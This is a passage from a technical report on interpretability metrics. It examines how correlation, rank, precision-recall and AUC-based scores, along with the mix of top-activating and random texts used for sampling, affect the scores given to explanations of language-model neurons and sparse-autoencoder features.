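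Rounding works only if almost no silent tokens end up above zero. The next table again uses the set with 10 active tokens in 1,000. The simulator predicts 1 for some of the silent tokens and 0 for the rest, but still ranks all the active tokens above them and in the correct order.

| Silent tokens with a prediction of 1 | Spearman score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 990 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 990 | 0.71 |
| 99 of 990 | 0.32 |
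| 495 of 990 | 0.20 |

The score therefore depends on the simulator's output format. OpenAI's read-out takes a probability-weighted average, which will rarely be identical for two tokens, so a Spearman correlation computed on its raw output would be limited by the ceiling. Claude 2 wrote its predictions on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 9, which makes exact zeros much more common. The same explanation could get very different Spearman scores from the two procedures, even if both simulators were equally good at applying it.

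Rounding the real activations also distorts scores. On a scale from 0 to 9, rounding to the nearest whole number turns any activation below about 6% of the maximum into 0. The weakest active tokens are then treated as inactive, and a simulator that detects their activity loses points.

### With clean zeros, ranks measure little more than yes or no

For two yes-or-no variables, Spearman and Pearson correlations are identical. If *m* of the *n* tokens are "no", they share rank (*m* + 1)/2, and the "yes" tokens share a rank *n*/2 higher. Replacing the values 0 and 1 with ranks therefore only shifts and stretches them, which doesn't change the correlation. If every value above zero in the ferry sentence counts as a "yes", both correlations are 0.75.

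When a unit is sparse, the gap between silent and active tokens takes up almost the whole range of ranks, even if the unit's activations vary a lot. Suppose a simulator finds all 10 active tokens in 1,000 and predicts 0 everywhere else, but ranks the active tokens in reverse order. Its Spearman score is still 0.9999. Ranks keep the peaks from dominating the score, but on such data they also remove nearly all information about which activations are stronger. Silent tokens affect the score so much that Oikarinen and colleagues found Spearman correlation unreliable in tests where they knew the right explanation.

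### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares tokens in pairs. A pair counts +1 if the real and simulated activations put its two tokens in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either has a tie. Tau is the average over all pairs, so a peak gets no extra weight for its size. But in a set of 1,000 tokens with 10 active ones, both tokens are inactive in 489,555 of the 499,500 pairs. Those pairs are ties and count 0, so even a perfect simulation gets a tau of only 0.02.

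Researchers commonly correct for ties in two ways. Tau-b adjusts the denominator for the ties in each list. A perfect simulation with clean zeros then scores 1, but if the simulator predicts a different value for every silent token, the highest possible score is 0.14, slightly below Spearman's 0.17. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out every pair with a tie in either list, so both simulations can score 1. Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma to tau-b because it always reaches 1 when two variables increase together perfectly.

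Gamma scores can be too high for explanations, though. In the set of 640 tokens, a simulator that picks only the peak gets a gamma of 1, because every pair involving the nine missed tokens is either tied or in the right order. A simulator that picks all ten active tokens and 300 silent ones also gets 1. A simulator can therefore get a perfect gamma despite very low recall or very low precision.

### Ranking only the active tokens

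Another option is to compute the Spearman correlation on only the active tokens. This removes the large tie among tokens with zero activation and measures whether the explanation predicts which activations are stronger, without one peak dominating the score. In the example with the reversed order, the score changes from 0.9999 to −1.

Arends and colleagues show that this ordering has little effect on the full coefficient. They split the coefficient into one part that depends on where the zeros are and another that depends on the order of the positive values. When both variables are positive on the same 1% of items, the order of those items accounts for about one part in 30,000 of the highest attainable value.

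The score depends on how a researcher selects the active tokens. Arends and colleagues estimate the ordering part from items where both variables are positive. With simulated activations, that rule would drop every active token whose activation was predicted to be 0. If a simulator predicted activation only at the peak, one token would remain, which is too few to compute a score. Selecting tokens by their real activation alone is fairer because it keeps the active tokens that were predicted to be 0.

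Neither rule penalises false alarms on silent tokens. An explanation as broad as "any noun" can score well if the simulator happens to give higher values to the nouns that activate the unit most. If the simulator predicts the same value for every active token, the explanation gets no score, even if it separates active tokens from silent ones perfectly. The samples are also small. With ten active tokens, the scores of predictions unrelated to activation strength have a standard deviation of 0.33 around zero, so about one in three would be above 0.33 or below −0.33 by chance.

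## What do precision and recall show that a correlation hides?

An explanation has lower recall when it misses tokens on which the unit is active, and lower precision when it picks out tokens on which the unit is inactive. A correlation combines both errors in one number.

The approximate formula for Pearson correlation on sparse units shows how much the single number can hide. Suppose that all the non-zero activations are the same size and the simulator predicts only 1 or 0. The formula then becomes

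$$r \approx \frac{\text{active tokens picked out}}{\sqrt{\text{active tokens}\times\text{tokens picked out}}}=\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

An explanation with 10% precision and 100% recall has a correlation score of 0.32, and so does one with 100% precision and 10% recall. The first is far too broad and the second far too narrow, but the correlation doesn't distinguish them. When activations differ in size, even a high correlation can hide a serious error. In the earlier set of 640 tokens, picking only the peak token gave a correlation of 0.96 but a recall of 10%.

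### The "stop" feature on a million tokens

EleutherAI's "stop" example is based on a real unit from OpenAI's neuron project. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high simulation score. In EleutherAI's version, the feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

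Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 tokens and the feature is active on 100 of them. The broad explanation, "the word *stop*", matches 1,000 tokens, including all 100 active ones. The narrow explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", matches 50 tokens, all of them active.

| | Hits (active, picked out) | False alarms (silent, picked out) | Misses (active, not picked out) | Silent, not picked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
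| Broad | 100 | 900 | 0 | 999,000 |
| Narrow | 50 | 0 | 50 | 999,900 |

The usual measures for yes-or-no predictions all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Definition | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
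| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of silent tokens not picked out | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC | area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 0.10 | 0.50 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Perfect recall therefore raises the broad explanation's F1 only a little, whereas an ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.55. IoU is the number of tokens that are both active and picked out by the explanation, divided by the number that are active, picked out, or both. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank explanations in the same order.

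AUC and AUPRC are more useful when the simulator gives graded predictions. A researcher can then choose any cut-off, such as 2 or 5, and count tokens with predictions above it as picked out. Each cut-off gives one point on a curve, and the area under the curve summarises all of them. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen active token gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen silent one, counting ties as half. If the predictions are only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, because both equal (1 + *R* − *F*)/2, where *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of silent tokens that the explanation picks out.

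Oikarinen and colleagues compute AUPRC by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that cut-off and adding up the results. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random predictions have an AUC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the base rate, the share of scored items that are active. The base rate here is 0.0001, so an AUPRC of 0.10 is a thousand times the chance level. They also warn against joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Doing so here would raise the narrow explanation's AUPRC from 0.50 to 0.75, because it would get credit for active tokens that are picked out only when the cut-off is low enough to include the whole corpus.

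When a study covers many units, the order of averaging can change the overall F1 score. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for predicting when neurons are active, computes F1 for each neuron and then averages the results. Suppose one explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the average is also 0.18. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.55 for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.55, which is far above the F1 of either explanation.

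Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this happens when researchers treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, instead of treating the explanation as a predictor of the unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares units from 36 SAEs with the 26 letters of the alphabet. In the most common case, 55% of the pairs, the unit was active on almost all of its letter's tokens (median "recall" 0.97) but also on many others, so its set of active tokens was 2.7 times as large as the letter's. In this report's terms, the letter is an explanation with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of about 0.36. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so "begins with *b*" would be a narrow explanation, like "*stop* after *don't*".

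### Why balanced accuracy and AUC favour the broad explanation

Balanced accuracy gives the 100 active tokens as much total weight as the 999,900 silent ones, so missing one active token lowers the score as much as 9,999 false alarms. The broad explanation loses only 0.00045 for its 900 false alarms, while the narrow one loses 0.25 for its 50 misses. Another explanation could mark all the active tokens and half of the silent ones as active, and it would tie with the narrow explanation at 0.75 despite a precision of 0.02%.

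False alarms and misses are weighted very differently in a small test with many active examples. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy for sets of 50 active and 20 silent texts, where one false alarm lowers the score as much as two and a half misses.

Researchers disagree about whether AUC is a poor measure for rare events. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, call this criticism a misinterpretation, based on simulations and a real case study. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally better when one class is rare. They derive a formula for each measure. In both, the researcher sets the cut-off at the prediction for each active token in turn and finds the false-alarm rate there. AUC is 1 minus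 the average of these rates:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the cut-off, π is the base rate, and *q*(*t*) is the share of all tokens with predictions above the cut-off. Dividing by *q*(*t*) gives a false alarm more weight when few tokens are above the cut-off. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbouring active and silent items raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top of the ranking. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance alone.

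That argument usually counts against AUC as a measure of explanations. People mostly use an explanation to infer that a unit is active where the explanation applies, so false positives among the highest predictions matter most. The broad explanation's AUC of 0.9995 is correct, because the word "stop" separates the active tokens from nearly all the inactive ones. But someone who relied on the explanation would be wrong about nine of every ten tokens it picked out.

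### Where to draw the line for "active"

The set of 640 tokens, with one peak of 10, nine activations of 1 and 630 zeros, shows how much all of these measures depend on the threshold for real activations. Only that threshold changes in this table, and the simulator's picks stay the same:

| Tokens picked | "Active" means | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Balanced accuracy and AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
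| Peak only | above 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Peak only | above 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten | above 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten | above 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Raising the threshold reclassifies some active tokens as silent. Precision then cannot rise, because the explanation picks out the same tokens and fewer of them count as active. Recall can fall, but it will usually rise, since explanations tend to fit strong activations better. On a sparse unit, balanced accuracy closely follows recall. F1, IoU and AUPRC may rise or fall, depending on whether the gain in recall outweighs the loss in precision.

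There is no standard threshold. *N2G* (2023), which tests the same kind of automatic predictor as *Neuron to Graph*, sets it at 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed fraction of the inputs as active, such as the top 5%, and test several fractions on a small group of neurons to choose one for each measure. They note that it is hard to find one threshold that works well for all neurons. A fixed fraction works especially poorly for SAE features. The top 5% of a million tokens is 50,000 tokens, but the "stop" feature is active on only 100.

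The threshold can also change which explanation scores highest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 100 units of an image model, starting with the top 0.5% of activations and gradually adding weaker ones. Colours became more common among the highest-scoring labels as the range widened, while objects did better in narrow ranges. This makes it risky to choose a high threshold just because the explanations look cleaner. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also cites evidence that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate. One alternative is to score separate bands of activation, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) does by computing IoU for activations between a lower and an upper threshold. An explanation can then fit one part of a unit's range without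 fitting the rest.

Precision, recall and F1 require a threshold for the real activations and, if the predictions are graded, another for the predictions. AUC and AUPRC use every possible prediction threshold, so they need only the one for the real activations.

### Precision depends on the base rate

The false-alarm rate of the broad explanation is only 0.09%, but its precision is 10% because silent tokens are so common. In a set of *n* tokens with base rate π, recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, the explanation finds π*Rn* active tokens and wrongly picks out (1 − π)*Fn* silent ones. Precision is therefore

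$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate as long as the active tokens are a fair sample of all active tokens and the silent ones are a fair sample of all silent tokens. Under that condition, the same two explanations would get these results at different base rates:

| Base rate | Precision, broad | F1, broad | F1, narrow |
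|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the corpus) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F1 ranks the narrow explanation first on the corpus, but the order reverses once the base rate passes about 0.09%. Even a test set that is far from balanced can therefore make "the word *stop*" look like the better explanation.

The problem is well known in other fields. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a detector that finds every positive case and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. With one positive case for every hundred negatives, half of its detections are wrong. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends estimating recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set, then using the formula to calculate precision at the base rate of interest. Its example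 is a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. An explanation with those rates would have a precision of 99.8% on a balanced test, 44% for a feature active on one token in 768, and 0.6% for a feature active on one token in 100,000.

A small balanced test provides little evidence about precision on a corpus, even if it produces no false alarms. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used descriptions of SAE units to judge 30 passages, half of them active. Their averaged ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the true labels and an AUC of 0.92, with three misses and no false alarms. This is good evidence that the descriptions helped the experts, but zero false alarms in 15 silent passages is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 18% at 95% confidence. If a unit were active on 1% of passages, even a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce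 precision to about 45%.

A high base rate makes precision easy to achieve. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that features active on a large share of tokens are trivial to explain. One of its SAEs has 2,048 features and lets 512 be active on each token, so the average feature is active on 25% of tokens. An explanation that picked out every token would have 25% precision and 100% recall for such a feature.

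Measuring precision on a sparse feature takes a lot of text. The broad "stop" explanation picks out one token in 1,000, so finding 100 such tokens to check would require simulating about 100,000 tokens, or more than 1,500 excerpts of 64 tokens. OpenAI's scoring sets had ten excerpts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes precision as extremely expensive to evaluate with GPT-4 as the simulator, and instead uses explanations that a simple program can apply. The method for building an explanation takes up to 16 activating texts and shortens each to the last few tokens that still activate the feature at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens one at a time to find which ones matter. This produces short word patterns, some with wildcards, that can be used to search a large corpus for false alarms with little compute.

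One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were reliable but incomplete. Another's had 0.06 and 0.05, so they were neither reliable nor complete. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, as for older ReLU SAEs, while precision was only slightly lower. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer stray activations that fit no pattern. But word patterns can express only simple explanations, so this method can't measure the precision of most explanations that GPT-4 writes.

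### An audit of GPT-4's best-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues found a cheaper way to test ordinary phrases in 2023. Instead of searching a corpus for text that fits an explanation, they had a language model write it. They studied GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which they count as about 1,700 neurons, or the top 0.6%. From these they chose 300 at random and built two sets of sentences for each:

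- To find false alarms, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on it.
- To find misses, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 judged whether each sequence fit the explanation.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, so they used a program to judge explanations about the form of words. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

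The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did contain some information. But even for the best-scoring explanations, more than a third of the phrases that fit the explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the sequences that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. Precision was 0.78 for explanations about the form of words and 0.62 for the others.

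The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them, so the explanation was both too broad and too narrow. Another neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, was also highly active on words such as "major" and "enormous". Among 100 explanations with misses, Huang and colleagues found at least six in which the neuron responded to opposites of the described concept. In most cases, though, the missed activations shared a coherent subject unrelated to the explanation.

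Huang and colleagues explain how such errors can coexist with high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the phrases that fit the explanation are false alarms. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts in OpenAI's scoring set exposes the mistake. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a −0.1 correlation with the simulation score. This suggests an explanation that scores 0.95 is no more likely to have a high F1 than one that scores 0.8, but it doesn't show how F1 varies across the full range of scores.

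Precision on a corpus could be higher or lower than their 0.64, because they count each of the 20 phrases equally, however often people use it, and GPT-3.5 writes the context. For the "stop" feature, the result would depend on how often GPT-3.5 wrote "don't stop".

### Does an explanation have to mean "all and only"?

Under the audit's all-and-only reading, the explanation "days of the week" is correct only if every mention of a day, in any context, produces some activation and nothing else does. An activation barely above zero counts as much as the maximum.

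One can reasonably object to this reading because OpenAI's simulator can give a high value to a clear case and a low one to a doubtful case, and OpenAI made claims only about top-activating behaviour. Since GPT-2's neurons are almost never exactly at zero, a tiny positive value on an unrelated word is weak evidence against an explanation. The explanations are also often loosely worded. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of them, and ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

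The objection is stronger for recall than for precision. With a higher threshold, weak activations on unrelated words would no longer count as misses, and recall might rise well above 0.50. But precision could only fall, because a threshold of zero already counts any positive activation as a success. Huang and colleagues also scored phrases of several tokens by their highest token activation, which made success easier. A graded reading could explain some failures on borderline phrases, but it is hard to see how it would explain a failure on "Thursday" for a neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week.

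In their audit, Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to each neuron's activation, which for a single neuron amounts to learning a threshold from data. Average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. The classifier did not optimise F1 directly, so another threshold might do better, but the small gain makes it unlikely that most of the errors came from activations just above zero.

A graded test can still take both kinds of error into account. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes using explanations to simulate an SAE's features, putting the simulated values back into the language model, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Each simulated value *s* is first multiplied by E[*sa*]/E[*s*²], where *a* is the real activation and E is the average over a training set of tokens. If an explanation causes many false alarms, E[*s*²] is large compared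 with E[*sa*], so the multiplier shrinks all of its predictions. If predictions are 1 or 0 and the feature has the same activation whenever it is active, the multiplier would be a tenth of that activation for the broad "stop" explanation and the full activation for the narrow one.

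## How does the mix of top-activating and random texts change the score?

Including top-activating texts raises a scoring set's base rate far above the unit's activation density. Correlation, like precision, depends on the base rate, so an explanation's score can change even if it separates active from inactive tokens as well as before. For the two "stop" explanations, the change is large enough to reverse their ranking.

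### How the base rate enters the correlation

Suppose that activations and predictions are both yes or no, written as 1 and 0. As before, π is the base rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The share of items that the explanation picks out, *q*, consists of hits and false alarms:

$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

The covariance of the two series is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only on hits, which make up π*R* of the items, and the averages are π and *q*. The covariance is therefore π*R* − π*q*, and substituting for *q* turns this into π(1 − π)(*R* − *F*). The standard deviation of the activations is √(π(1 − π)), and that of the predictions is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Dividing the covariance by both gives

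$$r = (R-F)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

*R* and *F* can stay fixed while the choice of texts changes π, and with it *q* and *r*. On the corpus of a million tokens, the broad explanation, "the word *stop*", has a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0009, and it picks out one token in 1,000. Its score is about 0.999 × √(0.0001/0.001), or 0.32. The narrow explanation, "*stop* after *don't*", has a recall of 0.5 and no false alarms, and it picks out one token in 20,000. Its score is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. At higher base rates, the same values of *R* and *F* give different scores:

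| Base rate | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the corpus) | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The two explanations have the same correlation score at a base rate of about 0.09%, which is also where their order under F1 reversed. At low base rates, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), which, like F1, stays the same if precision and recall are swapped. The broad explanation has perfect recall and the narrow one has perfect precision, so they tie on both measures when the broad one's precision equals the narrow one's recall. One active token in a set of 640 makes the base rate 0.16%, so any set of that size with at least one active token is above the base rate where they tie.

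If a sample contains no false alarms, *q* equals π*R* and the formula reduces to

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-\pi)}{1-\pi R}} \approx \sqrt{R} \quad \text{for small } \pi$$

The score then depends on recall and the base rate, and a perfect score requires only perfect recall. This supports Oikarinen and colleagues' finding, from their tests, that top-and-random correlation favours explanations that are too general. They say that heavy oversampling of strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall, and think this explains why Huang and colleagues found fairly low F1 scores among OpenAI's best-scoring explanations.

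### Ten sequences reverse the order

OpenAI's scoring sets were small, which adds to the problem. Suppose a researcher scores the "stop" explanations on five top-activating and five random sequences of 64 tokens, and each top-activating sequence contains one active token and no other "stop". The broad explanation produces an average of 0.29 false alarms in the 320 random tokens. If false alarms occur independently, about three samples in four contain none, and the broad explanation scores 1.00 on those samples.

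The narrow explanation covers half of the feature's activations, so it will usually catch two or three of the five. If it catches three, its score is 0.77:

$$r = 0.6\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 635}{3 \times 637}} = 0.77$$

If it catches two, its score is 0.63. The broad explanation, which is wrong on 90% of the tokens it picks out, therefore scores higher than the one that is never wrong. With one false alarm in the random texts, the broad explanation still scores 0.91, and it drops below 0.77 only when there are at least four. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one sample in 4,000 would contain that many. Such samples might be more common in real text, because a page about bus stops will use the word repeatedly.

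At the corpus base rate, a set with five active tokens would have 50,000 tokens in total and about 45 false alarms. The sample keeps the five active tokens but has less than 1% of those false alarms.

The result also depends on the tokens in the top-activating texts on which the feature does not activate, so two samples with the same number of these texts can penalise an overly broad explanation very differently. If each of the five texts also contained one "stop" on which the feature did not activate, the broad explanation would score 0.70 even with no false alarms in the random texts, and the narrow one would score higher again. Song lyrics might well contain both uses of "stop".

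### Top texts also change the activations to be predicted

The calculation so far keeps recall fixed and treats all activations as equal. In practice, selecting the top texts affects both. For activations of different sizes, the formula has one more factor:

$$r = (R-F)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

As before, κ is the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. The formula assumes that predictions are still yes or no, and that active tokens predicted "yes" have the same average activation as active tokens predicted "no".

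The last factor gave the score of 0.57 in the example with one peak of 10 and nine activations of 1. If a researcher samples only peaks of 10, κ is zero and the factor is 1, so the score for an explanation that picks out exactly the active tokens rises from 0.57 to 1.00. A high score on top texts may therefore be partly due to their activations being similar in size.

Recall is also likely to be higher on top texts, particularly if the explainer was given only top texts. Suppose an explanation covers the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and produces no false positives. Its recall is 100% on a top sample and 10% on all activations. If we treat activations as binary, its correlation is 1.00 on the top sample but about 0.32 on the whole corpus.

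### Why random texts alone are not enough

A random-only sample has the right base rate on average, but it usually contains no activations to predict. If one token in 10,000 is active and activations are independent, about 97% of samples of five 64-token sequences contain no active token, so the correlation is undefined for those samples.

Many features activate even less often. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens for an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B. On average, 30% of a layer's features were active no more than 200 times, or at most once per 50,000 tokens. For these features, more than 99% of random-only samples of 320 tokens would contain no activations. About 15% of the features were never active, so they could not be scored even on all 10 million tokens.

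These figures also depend on the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features with fewer than 200 activations fell to 15%, and only 1% were never active. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% of features were never active, compared with 15% for sequences of 256 tokens. The source and length of the "random text" used to score explanations therefore affect the base rate.

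Averaging the scores of many small random samples does not solve the problem. In samples with exactly one active token for the "stop" feature, the broad explanation scores 1.00 if it raises no false alarms and 0.71 if it raises one. Its average over these samples is about 0.92, although its score on the corpus is 0.32. The narrow explanation scores 1.00 when it catches the active token, but when it misses, its predictions are all zero and it has no score. The averages rank the two explanations correctly, but both are far too high because most of the samples that would have lowered them have no score.

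The simplest remedy is a larger uniform sample, provided that the researcher pools all its tokens into one correlation. If a feature is active on one in 10,000 tokens, a 95% chance of including at least one active token requires about 30,000 tokens, or 470 sequences of 64. If it is active on one in 50,000, about 2,300 sequences are needed. One active token is far too few for a reliable score, and an average of five would require 50,000 and 250,000 tokens respectively. Paulo and colleagues say researchers accept the bias of top-and-random sampling because simulating hundreds of texts per feature is expensive.

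### Random texts with at least one activation

Another remedy is to sample at random from the texts in which the unit activates at least once. The real activations then always vary, and weaker activations appear about as often as they do across all such texts, so the sample no longer over-represents the strongest ones.

Keeping only sequences with at least one active token sets a minimum for the base rate. With 64-token sequences, the base rate is at least 1.6%, whether the feature's density is one in 1,000 or one in a million. At a density of one in 10,000, only about one sequence in 157 qualifies. If the silent tokens in the kept sequences are typical of the corpus, the broad "stop" explanation scores 0.97 on those sequences and the narrow one scores 0.70.

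Such a sample mainly tests whether an explanation can locate the active tokens in a text already known to contain at least one. It can't test whether the explanation would wrongly apply to texts where the unit never activates, which make up nearly all texts for a sparse unit.

### Sampling across activation levels

Researchers can also divide the active texts into bands by activation strength and draw from each band, which is called stratified sampling. EleutherAI's detection test uses ten equal-sized bands (deciles) and draws five texts from each, for a total of 50. The judge receives these 50 texts in random groups of five, mixed with silent texts.

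If the bands are deciles, strong and weak activations appear in the sample in the same proportions as among all activating texts. Bands of equal width, such as 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, overrepresent strong activations, though less than a sample drawn only from the top does. This is because each band gets the same number of texts, even if the highest contains only a handful of activations and the lowest contains thousands.

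*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that a unit's top inputs do not reliably predict what activates it at lower levels, so scoring needs to include some weakly activating inputs.

Sampling by decile corrects the mix of strong and weak activations, so it gives a fair estimate of recall, but it does not correct the proportion of active to silent texts. The 71% share of active texts in EleutherAI's set depends on how many the researchers included, so a correlation computed directly on that set would still reflect the wrong base rate.

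### Weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection

If a researcher knows each item's chance of entering the sample, they can use weights to restore the proportions of the corpus. The usual weight is the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one-in-20 chance stands for 20 items in the corpus. The researcher then uses weighted averages throughout the correlation formula.

For the "stop" feature, suppose that the five top texts are a random choice from the 100 texts that activate it. Each active token in the sample then has a weight of 20. If the 320 random tokens represent the 999,900 silent tokens of the corpus, each has a weight of about 3,125. (The silent tokens in the top texts represent such a small part of the corpus that the calculation can leave them out.) The weighted score of the broad explanation depends almost entirely on how many false alarms are in the random texts:

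| False alarms in the random texts | Share of samples | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

The true score is 0.32, but no sample gives a result close to it. The weights are correct, since a sample contains 0.29 false alarms on average, and with a weight of 3,125 each, these come to the 900 in the corpus. But any single sample contains either no false alarms, which makes the explanation look perfect, or at least one, which makes it look much worse than it is. The same calculation helps explain the low scores that Bricken and colleagues got when they weighted their tokens.

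Weighting therefore removes a known imbalance but doesn't add the missing information. Adding it requires sampling more silent tokens, or choosing silent tokens on which the explanation is likely to be wrong.

### Levels that were never sampled

Weighting cannot work for activation levels that had no chance of selection, because the inverse of a zero probability is undefined and the sample contains no items at those levels to weight.

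Two invented features both have an activation of 10 on the same 100 tokens of a million-token corpus. Feature A has an activation of 0 everywhere else, while feature B also has an activation of 5 on 900 tokens about an unrelated subject. An explanation that picks out exactly the 100 strongest tokens scores 1.00 for feature A and 0.55 for feature B on the whole corpus.

Now suppose the researcher draws active tokens only from the top level and silent tokens only from those on which both features are silent. The sample then contains the same texts, activations and predictions for both features. Any weighting of the sample gives them the same score, which can't be right for both.

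A top-and-random sample is less extreme because its random half gives every activation level some chance of selection. But that chance is very small for Feature B's 900 weaker tokens. They make up 0.09% of the corpus, so about three in four samples of 320 random tokens would contain none of them, and the researcher would have no sign that the second subject exists.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws informative items more often and corrects for this with weights. *Beyond Top Activations* uses it to evaluate explanations of image-model neurons, with people judging whether each image fits the explanation. The aim is to estimate the correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. The researchers estimate that labelling all 50,000 images for one neuron explanation would cost about $600.

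The activations of all the images are already known, because a computer can produce them cheaply. Only the labels are expensive. An image is informative if it contributes a lot to the correlation, so the ideal chance of selecting image *x* is proportional to

$$q^{*}(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

Here *ā* and *c̄* are the distances of the activation and the label from their averages. (In the formulas for importance sampling, *q* is a chance of selection instead of the share of items picked out.) The labels are what the study is meant to find out, so the researchers replace them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. They then mix these guided chances with uniform ones, where *p* is the chance under uniform sampling:

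$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Finally, they weight each image by *p*/*q*. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection, including those that SigLIP scores wrongly. It also keeps *q* from falling below 0.2*p*, so no weight can exceed 5 and one unlucky draw can't dominate the estimate as a single false alarm did in the "stop" example. In tests without label noise, reported in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, a suitable uniform share lowers the error by around 10% compared with none.

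The researchers describe the weighted estimate as unbiased. Strictly, this applies to the averages that go into a correlation. The correlation itself can still be slightly off if a researcher estimates the spread of the labels from the same small sample.

### How much the method saves

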